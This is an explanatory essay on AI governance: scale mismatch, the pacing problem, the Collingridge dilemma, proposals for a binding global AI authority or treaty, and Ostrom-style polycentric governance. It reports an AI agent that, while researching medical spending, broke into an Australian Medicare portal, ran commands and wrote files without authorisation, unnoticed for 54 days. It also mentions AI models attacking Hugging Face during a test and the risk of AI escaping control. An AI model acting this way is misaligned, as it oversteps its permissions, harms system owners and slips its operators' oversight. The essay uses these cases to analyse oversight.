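# Whether governance can keep pace with planetary-scale AI

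## What it means for AI to be global and institutions local

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A few countries, above all the United States and China, produce the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), but people in nearly every country use them. Most of the bodies that can make binding rules are national and need years to pass a law, while developers release better models within months. Lawyers, political scientists, AI developers and governments disagree about whether governance can keep up under those conditions, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they mean different things by "global", "local" and "keep pace".

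### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Staff at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had set their agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and wrote a small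 test file to the server. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 30 to tell anyone in the Australian government. Its email of 10 September went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

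During the break-in, only OpenAI could have stopped the agent, but the company did not know what the agent was doing. Services Australia could repair its server only once it knew of the hole. Prosecution was a slower option. Australia has an offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, but the lawyer Blaine Hattie, in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove intent or knowledge on the part of the company or person that deployed it, which is very hard when the agent did something its operator neither ordered nor foresaw. Distance does not cause this difficulty, which would be the same if OpenAI had its headquarters in Melbourne.

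Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI companies whose products break into other people's systems, so OpenAI chose when to give its warning and whom to warn. The government may introduce such a scheme with new laws from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Stone points out that OpenAI had roughly 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm on retainer, and that its representatives had managed to reach ministers' offices on other business. He concludes that disclosure must become a legal duty because the company holds almost all the evidence an affected organisation would need.

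In November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes powers to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not "rapidly" report incidents. Officials also proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. That would partly avoid Hattie's problem, because a court would examine the company's precautions and could disregard its intentions.

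### Two complaints that often travel together

Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reported that Albanese stressed the need for global safeguards after the breach. His home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that Australia's laws and systems had to "keep pace with the technology". Both may be right, but they were describing different problems that need separate remedies.

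Albanese's point is about a scale mismatch, in which a problem extends beyond the authority of the institutions that handle it. An institution's authority is limited to its jurisdiction, which is the territory, persons or activities over which it can lawfully make and enforce rules. Burke's point is about the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than anyone can make or revise the rules for it.

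Acid rain shows a scale mismatch with hardly any pacing problem. In the decades after the Second World War, sulphur from British and central European power stations acidified lakes in Scandinavia. Burning coal was an old technology that was not changing fast. Even perfect emissions laws in Norway and Sweden would not have stopped the lakes from dying, because many of the chimneys stood in other countries. The Scandinavians had no authority over those chimneys and had to get it by treaty.

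California is an example of the reverse, because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state can regulate the company directly. In 2025 the state passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers the safety practices of frontier developers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. SB 53 was less than a year old, but it did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The next month OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

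Part of the Californian gap, though, came from a decision rather than slowness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed the narrower one. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both, says the veto was a mistake. A year later, a government that decided against a rule can look the same as one that did not get round to it. People who cite the pacing problem do not always separate the two, but the difference matters because faster procedures would not have changed Newsom's mind.

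Both complaints apply to the Medicare case, and the dates roughly separate them. If Australia's planned notification duty had already been in force in June, it might have shortened the 30 days between discovery and warning, since a company with staff and customers in the country has something to lose there. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. That delay depended on how closely the company watched its own tests, and a rule on that would have to cover operations mostly outside Australia. Neither complaint explains the last nine days, between the email arriving and the prime minister's office being told. Services Australia needed no further authority to handle its own email, but staff took a while to read the message, check the claim and pass it up.

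### Planetary, international, local

Planetary-scale AI is AI whose inputs, users and effects cross most national borders, so that no single state contains all of it. It can reach that scale whether or not any government has arranged it. "International" describes dealings between states, such as treaties and wars, in which each government answers for what happens on its side. How far today's systems fit the description of planetary-scale AI is a contested empirical question.

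The breach illustrates why the distinction matters. Cory Alpert argues in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that Australians would have seen it as a political decision by an adversary if a Russian or Chinese entity had entered the portal. Here an ally's company did it, and nothing suggests that Washington or even OpenAI ordered the intrusion. Governments are used to answering one another's deliberate acts with protests, sanctions or negotiation, but that experience helps less when no one on the other side of the border decided to act. Alpert adds that a company's home country is no longer a reliable guide to how its AI will behave, which weakens the case for trusting or distrusting technology by country of origin.

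Institutions can be local in space or in time. A national parliament or regulator is local in space because its authority largely ends at the border. A body is local in time when its procedures tie it to a slow calendar of consultations, votes and ratifications. A world organisation that acts only by consensus may have members everywhere and still be local in time. Moving a task up to a wider body can therefore fix the scale mismatch while making the pacing problem worse, and a quick national regulator has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Much of the argument over institutional design is about how to trade reach against speed.

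### The Collingridge dilemma

Reforming procedure would not remove one cause of slow rule-making, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control because few people depend on it, little money is at stake, and its design can still change. But nobody yet knows what harm it will do, so nobody knows what to control. By the time the harm is plain, firms have invested, users have formed habits, and other systems have come to rely on the technology, so control has become slow and expensive.

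Australia's record in 2026 follows the pattern fairly closely. Before the breach, the Australian Government's policy, set out in *Keep Australians safe*, was to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to monitor and test. In March, *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) noted that the government had also dropped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. Its national plan stressed data centres, telecommunications and workforce training. With no serious incident on record, any stricter rules would have been based on guesswork. After the breach, the government knew much more about what to ask for, but it was making its demands while decisions on data centres were under way and its technology relations with the United States were at stake.

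Yet the dilemma is less severe than it first appears, because regulators may lack knowledge that others already have. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its tests well enough. If that is right, people inside the company knew about the problem early and governments did not. Duties to disclose help regulators learn enough to act sooner. Collingridge himself wanted to make late control easier, and advised decision-makers to prefer technologies and policies that people can still correct after a mistake.

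### Three readings of "keep pace"

In the plainest reading, governance keeps pace if rules change as fast as the technology does. Australia failed this test, since the breach came in June 2026 and new laws will come in 2027 at the earliest. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* reports a warning from allied governments that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Few legislatures revise anything that quickly. But this is a strange test to want to pass, because a statute that changed with every model release would be hard to obey, and a well-made general rule may need no revision at all. The "failure to prevent" offence, for instance, mentions no particular kind of model.

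On a looser reading, governance keeps pace as long as harm stays within bounds, even though the rules lag. The June case looks better by that standard. Albanese called the direct effects minor, and the damage was limited because the portal was separate from the systems that hold patient records. No rule about AI played a part in that separation, so the outcome is little evidence of how the next incident will go. Containment is also hard to measure. Stone asked people in government how much staff time and outside help the incident had required and how much work it had delayed, and nobody could tell him.

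The last reading concerns the ability to stop or reverse a dangerous step in time. This does not require fast law-making if regulators already have the power to act. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days, under statutes that were decades old. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI had such power, and it could not use it until it knew there was something to stop. Stone records that OpenAI did pause some work with its most capable models afterwards. The time available to act depends on the danger. Alpert observes that the Australian government had weeks to investigate, but that leaders might have minutes in a sharper crisis.

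The same institution can pass under one of these readings and fail under another. A regulator with old rules and a working off-switch passes under the last reading but fails under the first. A parliament that amends its AI act every year but has no way to learn what goes on inside a laboratory passes under the first and fails under the last. People who disagree about whether governance can keep pace may therefore both be correct, each under a different reading.

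### Where the rules come from now

AI already has rules, or at least commitments, at every level. Companies write their own, such as OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Countries legislate, and so do governments within them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have effects around the world. The European Union makes law for a region. Groups of countries also act together, as the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, did when it issued its cyber warning. The United Nations, which includes nearly every country, has a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but neither can bind anyone.

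This arrangement is fragmented, meaning that rule-making is divided among bodies that do not answer to one another and may overlap, conflict or leave gaps. Australia, California and the European Union, for example, cannot give each other orders. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no agreed hierarchy. The term is less negative than "fragmentation", since some regime complexes work tolerably well.

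Four answers to the problem have serious defenders. The first is to create a single global authority whose rules bind every developer, so that developers can't avoid them by choosing where to operate. The second is to divide the work among institutions at several levels and give each task to the lowest level able to do it well, a principle called planetary subsidiarity when applied globally. The third is to leave control with national governments, which already have the courts, police and legitimacy that a world body would have to build. The fourth is to help governance keep pace by slowing AI development, making institutions faster, or both.

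## The case for one binding global authority

The argument for a single world authority has three premises. Some harms from AI cross every border, so the least careful jurisdiction determines everyone's risk. States and companies that hold back alone fall behind those that don't. Only a body with binding powers can remove the incentive to press ahead. People who accept all three premises still disagree about what form the authority should take. Their proposals range from a corps of inspectors to a treaty that halts the development of more capable AI.

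### The least careful jurisdiction

Advocates of a world authority are concerned with AI dangers that cross borders, such as a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen, or one that escapes its developers' control and copies itself abroad. Their argument does not apply to many other AI harms. If a French employer's hiring software discriminates against women, for example, the victims are in France and French courts can deal with it.

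A hypothetical example shows how much the overall risk can depend on the least reliable jurisdiction. Suppose that ten jurisdictions each host one project that could produce a dangerous system. Nine of them each have a 99 per cent chance of stopping it, and the tenth has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that at least one dangerous system gets through is about 54 per cent. Making the nine perfect would reduce that only to 50 per cent, while raising the tenth to 99 per cent would reduce it to below 10 per cent.

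Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, apply this reasoning to AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else continued, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Companies can also move to places with weaker rules, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. The international lawyer Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives this as one reason why the need for a global response looks self-evident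 in theory.

The premise applies only to jurisdictions that could host such a project, and these are few for now because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Miotti thinks this makes a ban enforceable today, but that it may not stay enforceable for much longer, because better algorithms and hardware could bring superintelligence within reach of small groups. For now, then, an agreement among a handful of states would cover most of the danger. The case for a body that covers every state grows stronger as training gets cheaper.

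### The incentive to race

A simple game shows why careful states might not stay careful. Two rivals, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

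Now add an authority that detects a racer with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. On average, racing costs *pF* more than before. Against a rival who restrains, racing is worth 4 − *pF*, and restraint pays if 3 is greater than that. Against a rival who races, racing is worth 1 − *pF*, and restraint pays if 0 is greater than that. Both conditions come to the same thing:

*pF* > 1

With a penalty of 5, the authority must catch more than one racer in five (*p* > 0.2) to deter racing. With a penalty of 2, it must catch more than half. If the penalty is 1 or less, even catching every racer does not deter racing.

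The threshold is low because the game's payoff for racing alone is only slightly higher than its payoff for joint restraint. Some strategists think the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military and economic lead. If that raises the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 10, *pF* must exceed 7 for restraint to be the better choice against a restrained rival, and a penalty of 5 fails even if inspectors catch every violation. Fines and sanctions are then too weak, and the authority must be able to stop the project before it succeeds.

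The game changes in the other direction if racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, say 2. A now does best to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 1 + *q*, so A restrains once *q* is above one half. In this game the rivals need reassurance more than punishment, and an inspectorate that only reported honestly on both sides could be enough.

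Many advocates of a ban believe something close to this second version. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government. If all governments agreed, the authority would need few penalties. But governments may disagree about the payoffs. One that expects its engineers to keep control of superintelligence expects a payoff of 4 or 10 where its rival expects a disaster, and the authority would need penalties mainly for governments of that kind.

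The arithmetic is the same whether the penalty comes from a world body or from other states. States could use sanctions or export controls, which is how Miotti would deal with countries outside a treaty. The usual answer is that states punish unreliably. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so each government would like another to go first, and all of them are tempted to spare their allies. A standing authority with fixed procedures would make the penalty more predictable. That is a reason to prefer one, but it doesn't show that nothing else could work.

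### Inspectorates and joint laboratories

The Institute for Law and AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models. The models differ greatly in the power these bodies could have over AI developers.

| Model | Common precedent | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | None; it informs governments |
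| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G20, treaty conferences | Informal pressure |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Common standards, usually applied by states |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspections, licences, bans |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Warnings and a coordinated response |
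| International joint research | CERN | None, unless it holds a monopoly |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Access, sometimes on conditions |

Most of these models would leave the incentive to race unchanged, although a scientific panel might persuade a government that winning would bring less than it thought. Advocates of binding rules mostly want the enforcement model, and the precedent they cite most is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent for AI in the OpenAI post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety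 standards, and restrict deployment. Projects below that level would need no licence or audit. The founders wanted the agency to deal only with risks to humanity's existence, and to let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. They also suggested coordinating the leading developers through either a joint project set up by major governments or an agreed limit on the annual growth of frontier capability.

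The real IAEA is weaker than the analogy makes it seem. Its inspectors can find and report a violation, but they depend on the UN Security Council to punish it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. In the game, a close copy of the IAEA would raise *p* but leave *F* to the states most likely to be racing. *International AI Institutions* summarises a design by Robert Trager and colleagues that avoids the veto. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, and its members would put up trade barriers against any that failed or that used AI from uncertified places. National regulators would still inspect companies, so the companies would have less reason to fear for their trade secrets.

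CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for a different kind of body that would build AI itself. LAION, a non-profit network for open AI research, asked for a public facility with at least 100,000 top-grade chips, run on open-source principles. Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed a joint safety project that would have access to companies' models and would have to keep much of its work secret. Neither would stop anyone from racing to develop AI, and an open laboratory that published its advances might help those who are racing.

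A joint laboratory removes the incentive only if the work is illegal everywhere else. Miotti has proposed a consortium with the world's only advanced AI facility, alongside a global moratorium on training above a set amount of computing power. The idea goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand nuclear activities to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Soviet Union would not accept it, partly because the Americans meant to keep their bombs until the controls were working. Daniel Dewey, who proposed a similar monopoly for hazardous AI, conceded that it might be politically intractable.

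Some proposals combine the models. In the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, low-risk AI would need no international rules and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

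Treaty proposals have become more numerous and more detailed since *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft. Scher and colleagues published the fullest proposal in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles. Their draft would forbid members from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone in their jurisdiction to develop it.

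The proposal measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report its code and data and get approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

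To make the limits enforceable, states would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. A technical body would track the production and sale of new chips. (How well inspectors could detect cheating is a separate and disputed matter.)

The draft also restricts research, a step that Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They include it because better algorithms would otherwise make the ceiling ineffective. They use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, is 100 times the level at which monitoring begins. At the estimated rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it unmonitored. The draft therefore bars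 research that would significantly raise general capabilities or undermine the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement. A state accused of a violation would have five days to answer. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could carry out cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. A member leaving would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not go on to build superintelligence.

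Even the most demanding proposal would not create a world government. Its main bodies are a council of two states and a technical staff, and it would rely on its members' armies and treasuries for enforcement. If one of the two founding states cheated, it could veto any harsh ruling, while the other could veto any lenient one. Restraint between them would therefore depend on what each could do to the other outside the council.

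### Objections to a single body

One common worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve its most powerful members or the companies it regulates. A council of two would also give the other 190 or so states no vote on the limits they would live under. Scher and colleagues answer that the council reflects where power lies, could expand, and can change the rules quickly because it is small. They admit that central control of chips and surveillance of researchers could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is worse because a successful company could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply is weaker against people who want strong rules from several public bodies than against those who would let the race continue, since the former support neither central control nor the race.

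In 2023, OpenAI's founders thought that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not succeed. Their proposal, an agency to license its development, would be less intrusive, but it relies on someone knowing how to make a superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues reject it for that reason, since no regulator can certify a system as safe when nobody knows how to tell whether it is.

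A single body might also attempt too much. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay in a Yale journal, warns that one agency could not cope with everything from biometric surveillance to autonomous weapons, and that rival members would pull it in different directions. This is a good reason not to hand all of AI policy to one organisation, but it hardly applies to proposals with a narrow mandate, such as those from OpenAI's founders and MIRI.

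If the world has only one regulator, its mistakes apply everywhere. How much safer several regulators would be depends on how they divide the work. Suppose three independent regulators test the same model, each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw, and any one of them can block release. All three will miss the flaw one time in a thousand, while a lone regulator will miss it one time in ten. But if each regulator supervises only the projects on its own territory, no other regulator checks its work, and a lapse in one place harms everyone. A world authority could get some of the benefit of separate regulators by keeping rival teams inside it. The MIRI draft does this by requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run separately, and by committing both countries to use their own intelligence services to check compliance. This arrangement gives less protection against an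 error that both teams share, such as a training limit set too high.

International bodies are also slow to set up. Governments created the IAEA in 1957, but it got its first safeguards document only in 1961 and its leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. It gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. START I, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years to negotiate, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. AI is developing far too quickly for negotiations to take that long.

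MIRI proposes building up to the authority in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and by counting the chips on their own territory. They would then open secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. Once the authority existed, the head of its technical body could change a limit immediately, for up to thirty days, without asking the council. That deals with slow revision, but slow founding is still a problem because the early stages would bind nobody while the race continued.

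### Whether it takes a catastrophe

Chesterman thinks the delay has a deeper cause. He argues that major changes in world institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations came out of the First World War and the United Nations out of the Second. The IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres. If he is right, a binding AI authority will not exist until something terrible has happened, which for people who fear extinction would be too late. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

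The Montreal Protocol, which Chesterman himself brings up, is the best counterexample. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. British scientists had alarmed them in 1985 by reporting a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, but there had been no mass deaths. To counter the incentive to stay out, members agreed to restrict trade in the gases with non-members, which made it costly to be the lone producer. Members could also tighten the agreed cuts without ratifying a new treaty each time.

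AI shares one of the features that made the Montreal Protocol possible, a small number of producers, but it lacks others. Chemical companies could see substitutes coming and expected to sell them, and militaries did not see chlorofluorocarbons as decisive in war. Scientists also came to agree about the ozone layer, whereas Chesterman sees no consensus on AI and even less willingness to coordinate. The protocol shows that a binding regime can come before a catastrophe when countries lose fairly little by giving something up, but it offers little evidence about whether this can happen with a technology that governments regard as the key to military and economic power.

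Chesterman's list has a weakness, because it includes only the disasters that produced institutions. Governments have also lived through crises without building much in response, as he notes of climate change, so a disaster may be necessary but not sufficient for new institutions.

### The United Nations in 2024 and 2026

Supporters of a world agency for AI had a chance to get one before any disaster. António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of an IAEA for AI soon after OpenAI's founders proposed it (Klein and Patrick, 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). He appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework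 for data, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. It did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect or punish, but it left open the possibility of one if the risks became more serious.

That month's Summit of the Future adopted the panel and the dialogue. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for any ambitious institutional design. Klein and Patrick had already observed by March 2024 that the search for a single institution was fading. They thought the problems were too varied for one body, the companies and states involved too different, and great-power rivalry too strong. The advisory body had itself assumed in its interim report that there would be several institutions. The UN's own experts had not given its members a detailed plan for a binding authority, so the members did not reject one in 2024.

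The incidents of 2026 revived the idea of a binding global authority. On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly opened, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they urged mandatory safety tests, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). China, by contrast, had proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog argues for giving that body a treaty and the authority to monitor compliance.

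Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, welcomed the calls for coordination but addressed his own demands to each country separately. He wants governments to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and bar any company that fails basic safety requirements from their markets. A country with a large market could impose a real penalty on a foreign developer by barring it alone, but if a small country passed the same law, the developer might give up its customers there rather than comply.

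## The case for many institutions at several levels

People who want to spread AI governance over several levels favour polycentric governance, in which several centres of decision are formally independent but take account of one another. They take much of their theory from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009. She spent decades collecting evidence that rivals can often restrain themselves, whereas advocates of a world authority usually assume that rivals caught in a race need someone above them to do it. She studied fisheries, irrigation canals, forests and groundwater basins, and found many whose users had written and enforced their own rules.

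### Fisheries, canals and police forces

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all, where each herder gains by adding another animal until overgrazing destroys the grass. He thought only private ownership or central government could prevent this. Such a pasture is a common-pool resource, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as a resource that is costly to exclude users from and where one person's use leaves less for others. Ostrom objected that real herders can talk to each other and change the rules. In her group's laboratory experiments, players who could not communicate overused a shared resource even more than game theory predicted. Players who could talk did better, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises.

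Her team also compared cases from the field. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had rules about who could fish where and how. The team screened more than 500 published studies and kept the few that recorded enough detail, so these cases are not a random sample.

*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) contrasts two fisheries in Maine. Lobster fishers strongly influenced the state's rules and mostly obey them. The rules for cod and similar fish were imposed from above and relied on models that the fishers did not believe. Many ignored the rules, and the stock declined. The lobster rules appear to have saved the fishery, though they probably do not explain why catches later rose so sharply.

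Ostrom's earlier work on American police forces is more directly relevant to the question of levels, because it found that the best size for a provider depended on the task. In the 1970s reformers wanted to merge the many small departments around big cities. She and her colleagues found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Yet metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few providers ran the radio systems and crime laboratories.

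Ostrom hoped to find particular rules that worked everywhere, but had to give up. The successful systems had only more general features in common, which she called design principles. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists all eight:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for the people they affect
- monitors who answer to the users
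- penalties that depend on how serious a violation is
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that respect the users' right to govern themselves
- nested layers of organisation where the resource belongs to a larger system

A later review covered more than 100 studies that had tested these principles, and about two-thirds of them supported Ostrom.

### How far AI meets Ostrom's conditions

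A developer that releases a badly tested AI system uses up some of the margin of safety on which everyone depends. The model itself is not a common-pool resource, because its developer can close a customer's account and one person's question hardly reduces what is left for others. Paul Stern, Ostrom's co-author on the 2003 article, extends her approach to the risks of new technologies in *Design principles for global commons* (2011). He finds that most of her principles can be applied to those risks, though with difficulty.

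Boundaries are the exception. Stern thinks it makes no sense to draw them around a global commons such as the climate, which billions of people use. Frontier AI is easier to bound in one respect, because it has few producers. But those producers create risks for a much larger group. Lobster fishers who take too much ruin their own living, whereas an AI developer feels only part of the harm that its system does abroad. The boundary also weakens whenever a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because people can then run it without permission.

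Monitoring is harder for AI than for fishing. A fisher who sees an unauthorised boat can radio the others, but outsiders cannot see what an agent is doing on a company's servers. According to Stern, the heaviest users of a global commons are best placed to monitor it but also have a motive to under-report. He therefore wants independent monitors who answer to everyone affected. In the Medicare case, even the company took 54 days to notice the breach, so AI falls well short of this condition.

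Graduated sanctions suit only some AI offences. Communities in Ostrom's studies punished first violations lightly and repeat violations more severely. She found no case of the "grim trigger", a strategy from game theory in which one breach ends cooperation for good. A light first penalty makes sense if people sometimes break rules by mistake and the resource can recover. A regulator could respond to late incident reports with a warning at first, then fines and suspension. Escalating penalties would not work for a system that permanently escapes human control, because there would be no second offence to punish.

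Nested levels already exist for AI, from company policies up to the United Nations, but the upper ones leave out most countries. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives, while a hundred other countries had joined none. Stern adds that in a global commons, higher levels must not only allow lower ones to make rules but also supply knowledge and, on some matters, restrict local freedom. Local bodies may lack the expertise to make good rules, and they have reasons to push burdens onto outsiders.

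The speed of AI may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Dietz and colleagues write that commons are easier to govern when technology and social conditions change at a moderate rate, and that local institutions often fail when change is rapid. Many of the systems Ostrom admired had generations to correct their rules. Her evidence shows that rivals can sometimes govern themselves, but not that AI developers will. Ostrom also saw a need for wider rules alongside local action. On climate change, she called a global regime a necessity and valued polycentric action because it would start cutting emissions sooner and spur international bodies to do their part.

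### Planetary subsidiarity

The political scientist Jonathan Blake and the historian Nils Gilman proposed planetary subsidiarity, the rule that each task belongs to the lowest level able to do it well. They set it out briefly in *Governing for the planet* and at length in their book *Children of a Modest Star*. For them, governing well means keeping the Earth habitable for many species, including humans.

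Nation-states now hold final authority over nearly everything. Blake and Gilman think this leaves no institution of the right size for problems such as pandemics, and leaves towns and regions without the money and powers to deal with their own affairs. Noema's *Governing In The Planetary Age* describes the remedy as stripping the nation-state of many of its functions, moving some up to planetary institutions and others down to local ones. States would keep the work that suits them, above all deciding how to share economic gains and losses.

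Each planetary institution would deal with a single problem, so together they would not form a world government. A Planetary Pandemic Agency, for example, could monitor outbreaks and enforce preventive measures anywhere, which the World Health Organization cannot do, but it would have no authority over trade or crime. A planetary climate body would set how much carbon the world may emit each year. States would decide who pays for the cuts, and local governments would decide how to make them. Local governments could cut more than the required minimum, but not less.

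Blake and Gilman wrote their rule for the biosphere, and AI is not among their examples. They distinguish "planetary" things, such as viruses and the atmosphere, from "global" ones, such as flows of data and capital, which people create for their own purposes. By that definition, AI is global rather than planetary. The rule can still apply to AI, because the right level of governance depends on how far a problem reaches, regardless of whether nature or a company produced it.

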